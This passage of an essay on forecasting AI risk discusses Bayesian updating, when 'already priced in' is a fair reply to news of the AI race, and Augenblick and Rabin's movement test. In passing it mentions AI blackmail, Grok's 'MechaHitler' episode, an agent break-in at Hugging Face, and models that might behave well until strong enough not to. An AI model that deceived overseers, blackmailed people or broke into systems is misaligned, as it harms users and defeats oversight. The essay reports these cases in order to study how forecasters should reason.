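This is compatible with conservation of expected evidence, which averages over everything a forecaster thinks might be true. If the truth lies above her starting estimate, most of her updates will be upward. Suppose she starts out thinking that labs break 20% of the promises that become costly, and is about as confident as if she had seen them break two out of ten. The true rate is 60%. After she sees ten more promises, six of them broken, her estimate is 40% (8 out of 20). If labs keep breaking promises at that rate, her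 estimate is about 47% after 20 new promises and 53% after 50. Her estimate is too low throughout, although she never updates too little.

Yudkowsky's demand that people stop being surprised in the same direction every time is too strong as a general rule, because a run of such surprises might come from a reasonable starting belief that happened to be wrong rather than from bad reasoning. Farmer and colleagues chose the starting beliefs in their simulations, so their results show that rational forecasters could have made these errors but don't establish that the real forecasters were rational.

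The forecaster's sequence of estimates can help separate these explanations. If her estimates go from 20% to 40% to 47%, she is learning. If she instead returns to 20% before every promise and is shocked by every failure, she isn't learning, and she should make one large correction for all the failures she has ignored.

Learning should also be faster for some questions than for others. According to Farmer and colleagues, people learn quickly about things that fluctuate without long swings, or that repeat a regular pattern, as the weather does each year. Labs release models many times a year, so a forecaster can soon correct a wrong guess about the usual gap between releases. She will take much longer to learn whether that gap will keep shrinking, or how labs behave when they could lose years of work by keeping a promise, because she has seen few cases. Like the simulated forecasters of 1951,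 the tournament forecasters who expected low spending on training had a stable past to reason from.

A forecaster in this position should not make a large jump just because her errors have all gone one way, since she has already counted each of them. She should admit that her starting belief was wrong. Starting with no opinion might not have helped. When Farmer and colleagues gave their simulated forecasters flat initial beliefs, the typical size of the forecasters' errors was not much smaller.

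## When is "already priced in" a fair answer, and when is it an excuse?

A forecaster who doesn't change her estimate of the risk of catastrophe after news of the AI race may have accounted for the race years ago, or she may be avoiding an uncomfortable change of mind. Other people can't tell which from the unchanged estimate, so they have to judge mostly by what she said and did before the news.

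### The case for staying put

The forecaster who gave racing a 95% chance and put catastrophe at 38.75% should go to 40% once the race is public, then stay there until she learns something more than that labs race. If she instead treated ten reports of the same race as separate pieces of news, each with the first report's likelihood ratio of about 1.05, she would end up at about 52%. Everything beyond 40% would be double counting, because 40% is what she thought right for a world in which labs certainly race.

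When people who have become much more worried about the AI race expect a forecaster to change her view as much as they did, they are penalising her for having thought about the race early, even if her calm looks suspicious. Augenblick and colleagues found that people tend to overreact to weak evidence, so someone who hardly reacts to a headline she expected is often avoiding that mistake.

### An expectation that fits everything

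"Labs will race" is compatible with almost anything a lab might do. A forecaster who predicted only that can say "priced in" each time a lab moves up a launch, cuts its testing, or drops a pledge, and never has to update their views.

Suppose a forecaster would have said he had thought the outcome 80% likely whether racing turned out to be mild, typical or extreme. Only one of these can happen, so their probabilities can't total more than 100%, but his add up to 240%. Nobody notices, because he makes the claim only about the outcome that happens.

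In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu of the AI company Mechanize make a similar complaint about a different belief. They are replying to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares did not predict that models as capable as today's would be so easy to make friendly, yet have always called their theory compatible with the new evidence. Barnett and colleagues say the theory explains events only afterwards, whether because Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpreted their old claims or because those claims were too vague to be proved wrong.

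Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that a model's friendly talk is not much evidence about its motives, because its makers trained it until it talked that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could just as well suspect a coworker who brings cookies to the office, since he might be planning to poison everyone. That comparison is a little unfair, because nobody has trained the coworker to seem generous. But Yudkowsky and Soares also list six kinds of bad behaviour, including Claude's blackmail and Grok's "MechaHitler" episode, as just what their theory predicts. If bad behaviour makes their theory more likely, the absence of bad behaviour must make it at least slightly less likely. They can accept this, since they call friendly behaviour weak evidence rather than worthless, but they cannot count the six kinds of incident and leave out millions of ordinary conversations.

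Barnett and colleagues have some of the same difficulty. They say the six behaviours are typically human, but humans behave both well and badly, so a theory that AIs resemble humans also fits almost any behaviour.

Both cases are sound, which means that the phrase "already priced in" settles nothing until someone checks it. Five questions help.

### Is there a dated probability?

Memory is a poor guide to what a person expected. Before President Nixon's trip to China and the Soviet Union, the psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. After the trip, they asked the same people to recall their answers. Bernstein et al. (2016) report that participants who had thought the meeting unlikely remembered thinking it likely.

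The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political and economic experts for almost 20 years. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the resulting book, Collins notes that many of the experts claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had. They may have believed this, and someone who sincerely remembers expecting the AI race may also be misremembering.

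Carlsmith passes this test because he published his 5% for catastrophe and his 65% for the relevant kind of AI, and could later use them to find his mistake. A person who has only a memory fails, even if the memory is accurate, and the dispute over Yudkowsky's record shows how hard it is for witnesses to make up for the lack of a written forecast.

A written number can still mislead. Someone who makes 50 predictions can show people only the ones that came true, or write down 95% without believing it. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, also argues that a single probability is the wrong thing to ask for. It gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 but could be as high as 4/6. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from this sort of ignorance, not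 from randomness.

A forecaster who agrees might honestly record a range, say 15% to 60%. But a range that wide can stay the same through a lot of news, so she should also record what would move either end.

### Did the expectation cover how hard and how fast?

In the example with three degrees of racing, the forecaster's estimate rose 1.1 points when she learned only that labs race, and 24 points when she learned that the racing was extreme. If she had expected only that labs would race, and not how hard, she had priced in just the smaller increase.

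A forecaster can fairly say that the AI race was "already priced in" if she wrote down probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20% for mild, typical and extreme racing, then raised the probability of extreme racing when newspapers reported that OpenAI sometimes gave testers less than a week. Her estimate of catastrophe should rise too, since she had priced in the race but not the lost testing time. One of the superforecasters who predicted in 2022 that the largest training run would cost about $35 million by the end of 2024 would be making an excuse if he now said that the labs' spending had not surprised him.

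Asking for more detail can make forecasts worse, though. Collins describes an exercise in which Tetlock asked experts about the break-up of Canada, first as a simple question and then as a set of detailed scenarios. Their probabilities for the simple question added up to 100%, as they should, but those for the scenarios added up to 158% on average. The experts Tetlock called foxes, who combine many ideas, did worst, with totals averaging 209%. They had otherwise forecast better than the "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, but here they were no more accurate, even after adjusting their numbers to add up to 100%.

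Most people can probably handle only three or four degrees of racing. This test shouldn't require anyone to have predicted which week of testing a lab would cut.

### What would have lowered the estimate, and did it?

A forecaster who was 95% sure that the labs would race should have been prepared to lower her estimate 19 times as much if they held back as she would raise it if they raced. If she cannot say what her estimate would have been had they held back, she probably never worked out how much of it depended on the race.

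In April and May 2023, a group of forecasters tried to answer this question in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks looking for events before 2030 that would change their minds. They had to say how likely each event was and what they would believe if it did or didn't happen. The institute illustrates one of the more informative questions with a worried participant who starts at 25%. She gives the event a 20% chance, and says she will drop to 6.2% if it happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. The weighted average is 25%, so her numbers are consistent, and anyone can check later whether she kept to them.

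The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20% during the project. Six members lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Someone who says her estimate responds to evidence should be able to point to drops like these after good news.

Carlsmith criticises people who let evidence move them in only one direction. Suppose the person he overheard in 2018, who could be comforted only by abstract argument, puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 30%. A safety test has a 50% chance of a bad result, which would raise his estimate to 40%. If he would stay at 30% after a good result, his expected estimate is 35%. He should therefore say 35% now, and a good result would then have to lower his estimate to 30%.

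He might reply that dangerous AI would behave well until it was strong enough not to need to, so good results are no evidence of safety. Carlsmith accepts that some dangers give little warning. But if safe and dangerous models would behave alike until then, bad results are no evidence of danger either. If bad results are more common among dangerous models, then good results are more common among safe ones and are some evidence of safety. That evidence may be much weaker than the evidence from a bad result, because a model can pass many easy tests without anyone learning much. Carlsmith is also impatient with people who say their theory predicts nothing before the disaster, but later want credit for predicting some of what happened.

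Sceptics make the same mistake in the other direction. Carlsmith imagines a sceptic who will keep his estimate of AI risk below one in a thousand until the argument for it has conventional academic backing, such as a paper in *Nature*. Suppose he gives a 10% chance to such a paper appearing within ten years, and expects that it would raise his estimate above 1%. That possibility alone should already put his estimate above one in a thousand.

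A forecaster can easily cheat on this test by choosing an event that will never happen, as when a pessimist promises to drop to 5% if every lab shuts down next month. Finding good questions takes work, but the questions that the Forecasting Research Institute drew from its expert interviews were about nine times as informative as the most popular ones on forecasting sites.

People also fail to update their beliefs as they said they would. Tetlock calculated how far his experts should have moved after a surprise, given their own earlier probabilities. According to Collins, foxes moved 59% as far as they should have and hedgehogs 19%, and in some exercises hedgehogs moved the wrong way. A forecaster's stated willingness to lower a probability should therefore count for much less than having actually lowered it.

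### Did earlier plans reflect it?

Carlsmith advises people who say they believe something but don't act accordingly to stop and wonder. A forecaster who really gave the race a 95% chance should have made some plans that would still work if it happened.

METR can fairly say it had already priced in careless rivals, because the escape clause it suggested in 2023 shows that it had planned for them. An Anthropic employee who now says competitive pressure was always priced in has more to explain, because the company's first policy allowed for such pressure only in an extreme emergency.

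A person's plans can more easily show that "already priced in" is an excuse than confirm that she expected the race. A precaution that costs $10 million and saves $40 million if labs race, but is useless otherwise, is worth buying for anyone who gives racing more than a 25% chance. A funder who bought it has shown that she put the chance above 25%, but not that she put it at 95%. If a funder had the money and agreed with those figures but did not buy it, her claim to have been at 95% looks doubtful.

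Many people had no such choice. A student who expected a race in 2022 might have had no money, no influence and no reason to change her degree, so her lack of a plan is almost no evidence of what she believed.

### Is the claim about the same hypothesis?

A person can be right that he expected one thing and use that as an excuse not to update on another. McInnis avoided this when he told Karnofsky that the weakening of Anthropic's policy was "priced in", because the weakening was the event they were discussing. But it would be unfair to answer news of the break-in at Hugging Face by saying that labs were always going to race, because the break-in mainly showed how agents behave when they can communicate.

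Forecasters who agree about AI progress may still disagree widely about its danger, as the two groups in the 2023 project did. The median sceptic thought there was a 90% chance that someone would build AI better than humans at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100, and the median worried participant thought 88%. Their final estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by the same date were 0.12% and 20%. Members of both groups could truthfully say of the next powerful model that they had always expected it, though their estimates of catastrophe differ by a factor of more than 150.

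A critic can be too quick to say that a forecaster missed a hypothesis, since hypotheses are often connected. Suppose a forecaster was 97% sure that labs would race, and thought that a costly pledge had an 80% chance of failing if they did and a 20% chance if they did not. Her beliefs then implied a 78% chance that the pledge would fail, even if she never mentioned pledges. A critic who divides events finely enough can always find a hypothesis that she did not name, so it is fair to ask how her stated beliefs bear on it before deciding that she missed it.

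### A test that needs only the numbers

In 2021, Augenblick and Rabin published a statistical test that compares a person's movement, the sum of the squared changes in her probability p, with the fall in her uncertainty, p(1 − p). On average the two should be equal. The test doesn't require knowing what news she saw or how she interpreted it.

Suppose a forecaster's catastrophe estimate goes from 20% to 30%, 40% and then 50%. She made three changes of 0.1, so her movement is:

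3 × 0.1² = 0.03

Her uncertainty went from 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It rose, so the reduction is:

0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09

Her movement exceeds her reduction in uncertainty by 0.12. She kept changing her mind and became less certain, which looks bad. Augenblick and Rabin show that the excess for a single step from an estimate of p to q is (2p − 1)(p − q). This is positive whenever an estimate moves towards 50%, so the test detects a habit of drifting back towards the middle. Her three steps contribute 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02.

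But she may have done nothing wrong. Suppose that at each step she could instead have seen evidence that removed the danger completely and taken her to zero. For her estimates to be consistent, she must have given the three rises chances of two-thirds, three-quarters and four-fifths. These are all the paths she could have followed:

| Path of estimates | Chance | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
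| 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% | 40% | 0.03 | −0.09 |
| 20%, 0% | 33.3% | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 20%, 30%, 0% | 16.7% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 20%, 30%, 40%, 0% | 10% | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Weighted average | | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The averages match, as they must. A perfect reasoner would follow the worrying path 40% of the time, and anyone who saw only that path could not tell whether she was reasoning well or badly. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their main test only on collections of forecasts with a total movement of at least 3, which would take about 100 paths like hers, each on a separate question.

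Their own data on geopolitical forecasts easily met this standard, and the 20% excess in movement was too large for ordinary reporting error to explain. About 64% of the forecasters changed their forecasts too much. Those who did so in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half, and the correlation was 0.71 among people who made more forecasts than average. The excess therefore seems to be partly a personal habit, so a forecaster's record on ordinary questions may be some evidence of how she handles questions about AI.

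Augenblick and Rabin also applied the test to a website's running estimates of who would win baseball games, where movement was about 7% too small, and to a large sports betting market, where it was about 5% too large. The market's excess shrank to about 1% when they left out very small trades. Ordinary people can do far worse. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) applied the test to a national survey of the wages Americans expected to be offered and found more than five times as much movement as the fall in uncertainty justified.

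The test is much better at detecting people who overreact to news than people who dismiss it. Someone who forgets old evidence and reacts to each headline from scratch will move too much. Someone who reacts too weakly will move too little, which we can also detect with enough forecasts. But a person who answers "priced in" to everything and stays at 30% for ten years passes the test, because his movement and his reduction in uncertainty are both zero, and we can catch him only by asking the five questions. Augenblick and Rabin point out that a person who ignores a piece of evidence still satisfies their equation, because his estimates look just like those of someone who never saw it.

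### Pessimists who stayed put and optimists who always expected it

A pessimist might have been at 90% before the race became public and still be at 90% now, while an optimist has stayed at 2% throughout. He says he always knew labs would race, and she says she always expected commercial pressure. Both may be right to have ignored the news of a race by itself, but each should produce a dated record showing that they expected it.

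Commercial pressure is a vaguer idea than racing, since a company with no rivals also wants to sell its product. So the optimist has to show that she expected competition to make labs less careful, and how much less. Suppose she had given extreme racing a 5% chance, and catastrophe a 20% chance if it happened. That accounts for one percentage point of her 2% estimate of catastrophe. Now suppose reports that OpenAI had stopped testing rigorously for some of the worst dangers make her think extreme racing is 40% likely. Her estimate of catastrophe should rise to 8.6%, and she can't keep it at 2% on the grounds that companies always chase profits.

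The pessimist needs to look at the evidence of restraint. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI paused part of its most advanced work, and in September the heads of several labs called for a slowdown. Suppose he had given serious restraint a 5% chance, and would have lowered his estimate from 90% to 70% if he saw it. If he now thinks it 40% likely that the restraint is serious, he should lower his estimate to 82.6%. He may have good reasons to doubt it, since OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in September, but then he should be able to describe restraint that would convince him.

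Their past plans should also fit what they say they expected. If the optimist expected pressure to erode caution, it is odd for her to have argued in 2023 that voluntary promises made regulation unnecessary. It is equally odd for the pessimist to have spent that year persuading friends to join a lab because its promises would hold. Neither can estimate the probability of catastrophe from the labs' behaviour alone, because it also depends on how hard it is to make powerful AI safe.

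Both the pessimist and the optimist will be tempted to explain away evidence that did not fit their forecasts. In *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, Tetlock et al. (1998) found that experts defended failed forecasts by arguing that the predicted outcome had nearly occurred. Collins adds that almost none of Tetlock's experts made the same allowance for other people's failed predictions. The pessimist might say that the labs came close to not pausing at all, and the optimist might say that better isolation would have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face. Before using such an argument, each could ask whether they would accept it from the other.
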